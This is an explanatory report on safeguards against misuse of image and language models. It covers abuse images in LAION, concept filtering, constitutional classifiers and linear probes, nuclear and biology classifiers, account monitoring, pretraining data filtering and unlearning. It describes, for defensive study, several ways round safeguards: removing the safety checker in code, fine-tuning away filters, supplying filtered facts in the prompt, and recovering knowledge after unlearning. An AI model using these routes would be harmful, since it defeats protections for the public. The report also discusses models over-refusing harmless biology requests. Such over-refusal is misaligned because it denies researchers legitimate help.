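404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other organisations helped with the review. These numbers are a minimum, because hashes find only known images and some links in an old web dataset no longer work. Thiel concluded that anyone who had downloaded the pictures, even as late as 2023, probably held thousands of illegal images.

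LAION took its datasets offline. In 2024 it released a cleaned version with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). The new version protects developers who start from it, but it cannot change copies other people had already made or models already trained on the old one. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned.

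Removing the confirmed abuse images from the dataset probably does little to limit what a model can generate, so preventing new ones requires further measures. The confirmed images make up only about one in five million of the dataset, and image models can combine concepts they have only seen separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to generate abuse images without ever having seen one.

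### Can a model combine what it has not seen together?

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two non-profits, recommend that developers keep pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues call this approach concept filtering. The developer deletes every picture that shows a particular concept, in the hope that the model will be unable to draw anything that includes it.

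A developer could remove adult content, children or both from the training data. Removing adult content has worked poorly so far. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 trained it without the images that a classifier had scored as most explicit, but researchers later showed that it could still produce sexual pictures. This is partly because people disagree about what counts as "sexually explicit", so any filter will leave in some borderline pictures. One research team went further and removed all people from its data. Its model could not be prompted to draw a person, which prevented the harm but would make the model useless for most customers.

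Creţu and colleagues tested the remaining option, removing images of children from the training data. They trained image models from scratch on two public datasets of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures, with and without the pictures that an automated filter identified as showing children. They could not lawfully or ethically test whether the models could generate abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Human raters judged whether the models had produced one.

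To measure difficulty they counted attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

and they looked for the smallest *n* that brings this to 95%. When *r* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*r*, so a filter that cut the success rate to one in a million would force a user to make about three million attempts.

The real filter fell far short of that. With ordinary prompts, a user needed 12 attempts on the model trained on the smaller dataset and 9 on the model trained on the larger one. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23% per attempt. An automated search for better wording reduced the numbers to 9 and 7. The filter did have some effect. Raters were much less confident that any one picture showed a child with glasses, and the average apparent age of the children who did appear rose from between 7 and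 8 to about 15, which is still a child's age.

The main reason is that no filter finds everything. The one used here left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and more than 500,000 in the larger. Commercial models learn from billions of pictures. In a dataset of two billion, of which 7% show children, even a filter that finds 94% of them would miss more than eight million.

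Requiring a user to make a few extra attempts may still be useful on a hosted service if the provider also checks outputs. Suppose a model trained on filtered data produces a forbidden picture in 23% of attempts, and an output classifier catches 94% of those pictures. The user then succeeds in about 1.4% of attempts and needs more than 200 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. By then the service will have blocked over 40 pictures and will have ample reason to close the account. This example assumes that the two controls fail independently, which may not be true. A similar output classifier may well miss the same kinds of picture that the data filter missed, such as stylised drawings.

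Once users have downloaded a model's weights, the provider cannot cut off their access by closing an account, and they can train the model further. When Creţu and colleagues briefly trained the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, the number of attempts needed fell to the same number as for the unfiltered model on one dataset and to one more than the unfiltered model on the other. Personalisation, a technique that teaches a model to draw a particular person from a few photographs, worked as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones.

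To test whether a perfect filter would do better, the team used a concept that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen, a Pokémon character called Sprigatito that appeared after the model was trained. None of the team's prompts produced the character. After a little further training on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. Complete removal can therefore stop people who only have access to prompts, at least for a concept as isolated as a new cartoon character, but people who hold the weights could get around it with some extra work. The protection against prompting might also be weaker for images of children, because children have much more in common with the adults who remain in the data.

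Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight ones. They tested models that were small by commercial standards and used glasses as a stand-in for abusive content. They expect larger models to combine concepts better, which would make filtering even less effective.

### Testing without breaking the law

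The substitute reflects a wider problem with testing safeguards. For most risks, a developer can attack its own model and count the failures. But if a tester gets an image model to produce child abuse material during a test, the tester has created that material, and good intentions don't automatically make that lawful.

INHOPE explains that new EU rules recognise a limited defence for people who do not act "without right", which can cover certain criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. The defence depends on national law, so a company needs to check what its country permits and obtain any required authorisation before testing. The EU is also revising its criminal law on child sexual abuse. In June 2026, the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement that covers AI-generated material and systems designed to produce it. They still have to adopt the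 agreement formally, and each country will then have to write it into national law.

A tester without authorisation can separately measure how often a model produces nudity when the request concerns adults and how well an age classifier works on ordinary photographs. Neither result directly measures how often the complete system would fail on abuse material, so a provider that publishes a recall figure for this risk should explain what it used as a stand-in.

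### What else a filter removes

Deleting pictures of children from the training data also changes how a model draws the parents, toys and playgrounds that appear in them. On the larger dataset, Creţu and colleagues found that the filtered model was worse at producing a playground. Filtered models also drew younger women in response to prompts for a "woman" or a "mother". A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer relying on it would probably have missed these effects.

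OpenAI met a similar problem in 2022 with DALL-E 2, an earlier image generator. After using classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from the training data, it found that a model trained on the remaining pictures drew women less often than one trained on the full set. OpenAI suggested two causes: web pictures show women in sexualised settings more often than men, and the classifier itself may have been quicker to flag pictures of women. Either way, the filter had removed more pictures of women than of men, and the model learned the new proportions.

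OpenAI corrected this by reweighting, or making some pictures count for more during training. Suppose a filter removes half the beach photographs of women and a tenth of those of men. If each remaining picture of a woman gets a weight of 2 and each remaining picture of a man a weight of about 1.1, the original balance is restored without putting any explicit picture back. OpenAI trained another classifier to tell the filtered dataset from the original one, instead of sorting pictures into groups by hand, and gave more weight to the pictures that looked more typical of the original. Reweighting largely undid the shift.

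Reweighting restores the balance of the original data, including any bias it already had. It also cannot help much with a concept that the filter has almost entirely removed, because it can only increase the influence of the images that remain. In both cases, the developer would have to compare many outputs to notice the problem, as with other forms of harmful bias.

### Image models that anyone can download

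Stable Diffusion's developers released it with a safety checker, an image classifier that runs after the model and replaces flagged pictures with blank ones. Anyone running the model can remove the checker by changing a few lines of code, as with any filter published alongside open weights.

The developer's remaining options are weak. Filtering the training data slows down people who only write prompts, but further training undoes most of this effect. Thiel instead suggested that reputable download sites stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that people often use to make abuse images and that have no safeguards to block them. This would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

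The European ban on abuse material covers systems that produce it "without significant technical modification" and lack adequate safeguards. Deleting a few lines of code to remove a checker hardly seems significant, but training the model further on new pictures might be. If regulators read the phrase that way, a developer could not rely on a removable checker and would have to show that the model's weights resist misuse. The tests by Creţu and colleagues suggest that nobody can yet achieve this by filtering training data. AlgorithmWatch, which supports a ban, has warned lawmakers against regulating so heavily that they endanger open-source development.

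## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: monitoring a hosted model

An image service can do harm with a single picture, but building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice relying on a chatbot would need good answers to most of the questions along the way. On this basis, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that serious CBRN uplift for a non-expert depends on three things. The answers have to be reliable, because a novice can't check them, the model has to help with the great majority of the questions, and its answers have to be much more detailed and specific than a textbook's.

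The team therefore aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that work on most questions in a field. This is a more modest aim than blocking every bad answer, since an attacker who gets one such answer still lacks most of what they need.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

The system starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content the classifier should allow and which it should block. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. The forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted categories were essential for keeping wrongful refusals down, presumably because a classifier that had seen chemistry only in harmful examples would learn to block chemistry in general.

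The team turns the rules into a classifier in five steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals that crept in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
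4. The team adds a pool of harmless requests and answers, which it collects from contractors and not from customers' conversations.
5. The team fine-tunes a language model on the labelled examples until it can tell the two kinds apart.

If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain. Nobody has to collect real conversations about weapons, which are rare and private. But the invented examples may not resemble what people type.

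### Scoring an answer while it streams

The 2025 system used two classifiers, one for the request and one for the answer. Chatbots show an answer as they produce it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A check that waited for the end would either delay the whole answer or come after the user had read it. The output classifier therefore makes a new estimate after every token. Once the model has produced T′ tokens, the classifier estimates

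p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_T′)

where y = 1 means that the complete answer will be harmful and t₁ to t_T′ are the tokens so far. As soon as the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Training penalizes the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and the correct label for the full answer. One variant uses the highest estimate so far at each token. This matches how the system works in use, where it can't reverse a decision to stop an answer, and Sharma and colleagues found that it improved performance.

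In automated tests that included new kinds of jailbreak, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to get chemical weapons information with classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on Anthropic's public chatbot by 0.38 percentage points, or about four extra refusals in every 1,000 requests. Both increases are substantial for a company that serves millions of people.

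### A later design that reads both sides and checks in two stages

The same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. "Keep it warm overnight, then strain it" might come from a recipe for yoghurt or from instructions for growing a pathogen. A classifier given only the answer cannot reliably tell which. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), also from Anthropic, replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens together with the request.

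This worked better but used about 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model now had to check the answers. To reduce this, the team added a classifier about a third of the size, which screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the larger model. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flag triggers a closer check rather than a refusal. In testing, the small classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the larger model.

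The two-stage version used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Part of that saving came from an updated large classifier and more efficient software, which would have cut compute by a factor of three without the staging. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to process every exchange.

### Linear probes

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses numbers that the protected model has already computed. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of activations. The probe joins these lists into one, ψ_t, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

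p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

Here W is the list of weights and b is a learned constant. The sum inside the brackets, called a logit and written z_t below, can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a large negative logit becomes nearly 0%.

A probe that acted on each token separately would raise too many false alarms, since a single odd word can produce a high score. During training, the team therefore averages the logits over the last M tokens:

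z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

With M = 16, suppose that fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 10 (invented figures). The last token alone would give a probability of over 99.9%. The average logit is about −3.1, which gives a probability of about 4%, so only a run of suspicious tokens will push the score over the threshold.

In deployment, the team uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running score and gradually reduces the influence of older tokens. The computer then stores one number instead of the last sixteen logits.

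Each of the probe's training examples carries one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to e^(z̄_t), so that low-scoring openings have little effect on training. This weighting heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless exchange, which suits a streaming system because one false alarm cuts off everything that follows.

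Probes need very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many. In a test on stored attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of them and did almost as well as the larger of the two separate classifiers. Stored attacks are an easier test than live ones because nobody has adapted them to the probe.

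Probes also make different mistakes. On attack data, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system therefore keeps the probe's opinion and combines it with the classifier's:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Only a party that runs the model can use a probe this way, because the probe takes the model's activations as input. A company that buys access to someone else's hosted model normally sees only the text.

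### What happened to cost and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs as follows. The cost column sets the older pair of classifiers at 100.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
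| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design costs about one-fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. If the older pair still added around 24% to the cost of running a model, the new system would add less than 1%. Paid attackers also found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt.

The refusal figure comes from a trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. The new design can't explain most of the drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 points, because the older design refused only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it for comparison. Much of the difference probably comes from the thresholds, which the team set for this comparison so that each system would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

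A refusal rate across all traffic is also a poor measure of how often a classifier refuses the people who most need the forbidden topics. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a working biologist (again an invented figure). If a classifier refused half of those requests and nothing else, its overall refusal rate would be only 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A buyer with a laboratory should ask for the false positive rate on laboratory questions.

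### A nuclear classifier built with the government

Nuclear weapons pose an extra difficulty for companies because much of the information needed to tell a worrying question from a harmless one is secret. To address this, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and with the department's laboratories.

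NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept its classification low enough to share with Anthropic. The company turned the list into a classifier.

The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, some worrying and some harmless, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

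In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost none are in real traffic. The classifier could also raise a fair number of false alarms despite this result. If the test contained 100 harmless prompts, for example, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of such prompts would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them.

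The classifier did produce false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises and reviews flagged conversations in groups, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is mildly encouraging, though the testers were using deliberately worrying prompts and weren't trying to evade the classifier.

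### The same answer for a vaccine researcher and an attacker

Secrecy makes some nuclear questions easier to classify, since few people have an innocent reason to ask how to build a warhead. Biology has no such clear boundary. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Its developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either task could come from a drug company or from someone who intends harm, and the correct answer would be the same for both.

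A better classifier can't supply the missing fact, just as it can't establish whether someone consented to an intimate image. A provider that knows nothing about the user must either help both people or refuse both.

When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, it initially had a less capable Claude model answer almost all biology questions, including many that were very probably harmless. This was gentler than refusing to answer, but the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic said that it would otherwise have had to hold back the model for weeks or months, from programmers and lawyers as well as biologists.

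On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut biology switches by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology or drug development.

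The 0.05% refusal rate applied to a particular set of rules on a weaker model. As this episode shows, a company that becomes more worried about a new model can use the same technology to block a wider range of requests, and refusals will rise again.

An outside test of OpenAI's models shows a similar exchange of one error for another. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, keeps a set of requests that it thinks a model should refuse and another that it thinks a model should answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for two successive models with their safeguards on:

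| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

The newer model refused many more harmful requests, but the share of harmless ones it refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. It still gave some answer to about one in six harmful requests. Some of those answers may have been of little use to an attacker, since SecureBio has noted that non-refusals vary considerably in risk. Others may reflect disagreement about which requests a model should refuse. In OpenAI's own tests, run without the outer safeguards, the model responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones.

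### Harm spread over many requests

Each check described so far covers a single exchange, so it misses a weapons project that someone splits into many innocuous questions. Setting the threshold low enough to block those questions individually would also block every student and researcher who asks them.

OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with problems at several stages, so its plans worry less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. Its refusals, blocks and bans are meant to make that process slow and difficult. This reasoning, which is close to that of Sharma and colleagues, makes the account the natural unit to monitor, rather than the individual exchange.

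When an account passes a set level of risk, OpenAI examines it more closely, first with automated tools and sometimes with human reviewers. It can then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or suspend the account. Many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's app, so OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user. Without these identifiers, OpenAI might have to cut off a whole app because of a single user.

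One of OpenAI's responses combines a runtime control with a training-time measure. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal policy that covers more dual-use biology, and can switch that policy on in high-risk situations. This avoids burdening legitimate researchers with a cautious default for everyone, and mainly affects users who have already raised suspicion.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes five cases of scientists who had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that a single biology request can look perfectly legitimate, and that the pattern of requests led the company to act. This does not establish that anyone was building a weapon, and some of the work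 may have been ordinary science. Gounder, a physician, is troubled that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law would have stopped the research if it had chosen not to act.

### Verified access and its costs

When the risk of a request depends on who is asking and why, a provider can try to check both. In 2025 Anthropic let some users work without its classifiers after staff had checked that their organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept information secure. It now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research considers the institution, the intended use and the applicant's accountability. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program also considers biosafety and security controls.

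The argument for these schemes is strong. A broad block on virology is tolerable only if virologists can get access another way, and a provider that offers this can be stricter with everyone else. Verification is also much easier for a real laboratory than for an impostor. OpenAI still monitors verified users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of assistance for them.

But verification establishes where someone works more reliably than what they intend. OpenAI lists insiders and state programmes among the threats it has to plan for, and a state laboratory may have all the documents needed to pass verification. This is a good reason to keep monitoring users after approval.

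Safeguards can also hinder honest scientists who don't meet the criteria for special access. OpenAI offers such access only to selected institutions that have a service agreement with it, and admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. An independent biologist, or one at a small university in a poor country, may find it hard to qualify. Access has also lagged behind the models. In August 2026 Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models while it enrolled the first participants in a scheme it was setting up with the US government. Delays to vaccine and drug research also harm health, and refusal rates don't measure that harm.

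Monitoring accounts also means keeping records. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the Mythos models are available only to vetted organisations, which must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Many businesses and hospitals want a provider to keep no data, and a drug company may not want its unpublished research on another firm's servers. Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring of prompts and answers stored on the customer's own systems, which would reduce the conflict between monitoring and confidentiality. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic retains nothing.

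### What the laboratories run now

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the higher level, it could help experts develop a new one. Anthropic calls these levels CB-1 and CB-2, and OpenAI calls its similar levels High and Critical. In September 2026, each company treated its newest model as having reached the lower level in biology and chemistry but not the higher one.

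OpenAI and Anthropic apply safeguards without waiting for proof that a model has reached the lower level. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent in 2025 without definitive evidence that it could help a novice, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same conservative approach. Google DeepMind took the same precaution in 2025.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scans every conversation in two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a language model trained for the purpose identifies which category of threat, if any, the answer falls into and blocks high-risk answers. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm, not just the topic. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers on the model's activations. When they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses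 the answer while another check determines whether to block it. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

| | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Check during use | Real-time classifiers | Topic classifier, then a model that judges the answer; activation classifiers in higher-risk uses |
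| Result of a block | In Fable, a less capable model answers | The system stops the answer |
| Wider monitoring | Threat intelligence | Automated and some human review of accounts |
| Route for scientists | Life Sciences Verification Program | Trusted Access for Biology Research |
| Finding and fixing weaknesses | Bug bounty and rapid response to jailbreaks | Internal and outside testing, and rapid response |

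Anthropic judges that its measures make the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe low but "still not negligible". The company is assessing its own product, partly on the basis of details it doesn't publish.

Fable and Mythos are the same model and differ only in the controls that run around it. Anthropic offers one to the public and reserves the other for organisations it has vetted. Stolen weights would not include those controls, so Anthropic counts protection against theft among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

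## Removing weapons knowledge from training data, and what happens once weights are released

The classifiers around a hosted model don't remove its knowledge of weapons, and they aren't part of the weights. A developer who wants protection that lasts after the weights are released has to change the knowledge in the model itself, most directly by removing documents about weapons from the training data before pretraining.

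In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested removing weapons knowledge from the training data of language models that they trained from scratch. As a stand-in for real weapons instructions, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology, bioterrorism and the genetic engineering of viruses. The answers are fairly harmless by themselves, but a model that knows them probably also knows more dangerous related information.

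### A keyword list, then a classifier

The filter works in two stages. The team first had a language model read 24,453 documents on the target subjects and list their key terms, such as "pathogen". Software then searched every training document for those terms. The 91.58% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of them stayed in the dataset without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether each remaining document covered the target subjects or just ordinary biology. Because it processed so few documents, the classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

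The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from general web text and the last 50 billion from a mix with more instructional and specialised material. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keyword list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the later ones. The "weak filter" model used the same filtered pretraining data, but the team applied the classifier to the later documents and removed 4.96% of them. For both models, the team therefore removed most of the deleted documents using the keyword list alone.

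A keyword list also catches a lot of harmless text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the filter's recall at 98% but its precision at only 44%, so fewer than half of the documents it flags belong to the target subjects. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on standard tests, though they warn that removing this much text might have effects these tests don't detect.

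A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

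The team imitated an attacker who has downloaded the weights by fine-tuning the models on the documents that had supplied the keywords. Two passes through the collection took about 10,000 training steps, 305 million tokens and 17 hours on two specialised chips. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within several hundred steps.

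Even benign fine-tuning can remove a safeguard. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, one of the best post-training safeguards quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. A hospital that adapts an open model with a post-training safeguard to its own records could therefore undo that safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone with the skills and equipment to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce and a truly dangerous dataset would require rarer expertise. But they say researchers don't yet understand how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it could do.

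### Dangerous facts supplied in the prompt

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if that information appears in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. An attacker could exploit this by connecting the model to a search tool.

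Circuit breaking, a post-training method, closes this gap. It trains the model to produce different activations for harmful text, which disrupts how it processes that text. Models with circuit breaking failed the questions even when given the answer, and combining it with filtering gave the best results across the team's attacks. However, no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

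O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a paper with a search tool could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive when one abstract contains the answer, but weaker when a novice needs help finding, combining and understanding dozens of papers. NIST's definition of the CBRN risk includes that kind of help.

The same weakness could be useful on a hosted service. A provider could run a filtered model for everyone and let it read a separate library of dual-use documents when answering verified scientists.

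### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering does not seem to help with every harmful behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data and then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, some of these models were easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such family of filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

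Their explanation is that knowledge differs from propensities. The steps of a laboratory procedure are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in its knowledge. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or go along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular fact. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, and it may need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it.

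This hypothesis would explain why, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering limits broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. If it is right, developers have good reason to filter virology papers but should rely on post-training and output checks for hateful text.

### Anthropic's 33%

In the same month, August 2025, Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered pretraining data and one on data with CBRN information filtered out. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because accuracy above the 25% expected from random guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

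There were four options per question, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above that, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On this assumption, the unfiltered model knew about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points either way, so the reduction in the share known could be anywhere from 25% to 41%.

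The unfiltered model had so little relevant knowledge that the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect stronger models. Qwen3.5, a more recent open-weight model, correctly answers about 83% of the biology questions in WMDP.

Chen and colleagues also compared six types of classifier on invented documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, did best, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. They fine-tuned a much smaller model, which did almost as well, and then tried Sonnet as a second check on its decisions. Filtering was meant to lower scores on the CBRN questions, but the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differed too much from the invented documents. A developer therefore can't judge a data filter by its classification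 score alone, and has to train a model on the filtered data and test that model.

The filter chosen in the study caused no significant drop in general ability, including in ordinary chemistry and biology. The study left for future work the question of whether fine-tuning could undo the filter's effect.

### Why unlearning comes undone

Filtering requires a decision before pretraining, when a developer may not yet know what the model will be able to do. Unlearning is tempting because it works on a finished model. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to make this quantity small:

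‖φ(harmful text) − *cu*‖² + α‖φ(other text) − φ₀(other text)‖²

φ denotes the model's activations at one layer, and φ₀ denotes those activations before unlearning. The first term pushes the activations for harmful text towards a random direction *u*, with a strength set by *c*. The second term keeps the activations for all other text close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term. The model then answers poorly on the forbidden subject and normally elsewhere.

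Unlearning may leave the facts in the weights. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, and its accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed, and accuracy rose to 78.3%. That data can hardly have taught the model virology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around barely changed abilities.

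Removing knowledge more aggressively does more harm than good, because the same weights support both dangerous and ordinary abilities. Jin and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which reverses normal training to make the model worse at predicting the harmful documents. It brought Qwen3.5 down to exactly 25% on the biology questions, but it also cut its score on school-level maths problems from 85.8% to zero.

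### Filtering words instead of documents

Dangerous and harmless text often appear in the same document. An article about genetically modified crops may contain two sentences on vaccine production, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while keeping knowledge of biology.

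Researchers labelled medical tokens in a sample of text and used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier read the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" could refer to a disease or a computer program. The researchers then tried two ways of handling the tokens it flagged. In loss masking, the language model still reads the flagged tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

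Removal had a much larger effect. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and were not noticeably worse at other subjects.

The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine a model picks up from the remaining text, not how much effort an attacker needs to put the knowledge back. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attacks, restoring the knowledge to the largest model with tokens removed took about nine times as much medical text as for the one with documents removed, and 13 times as much as for a model treated with RMU.

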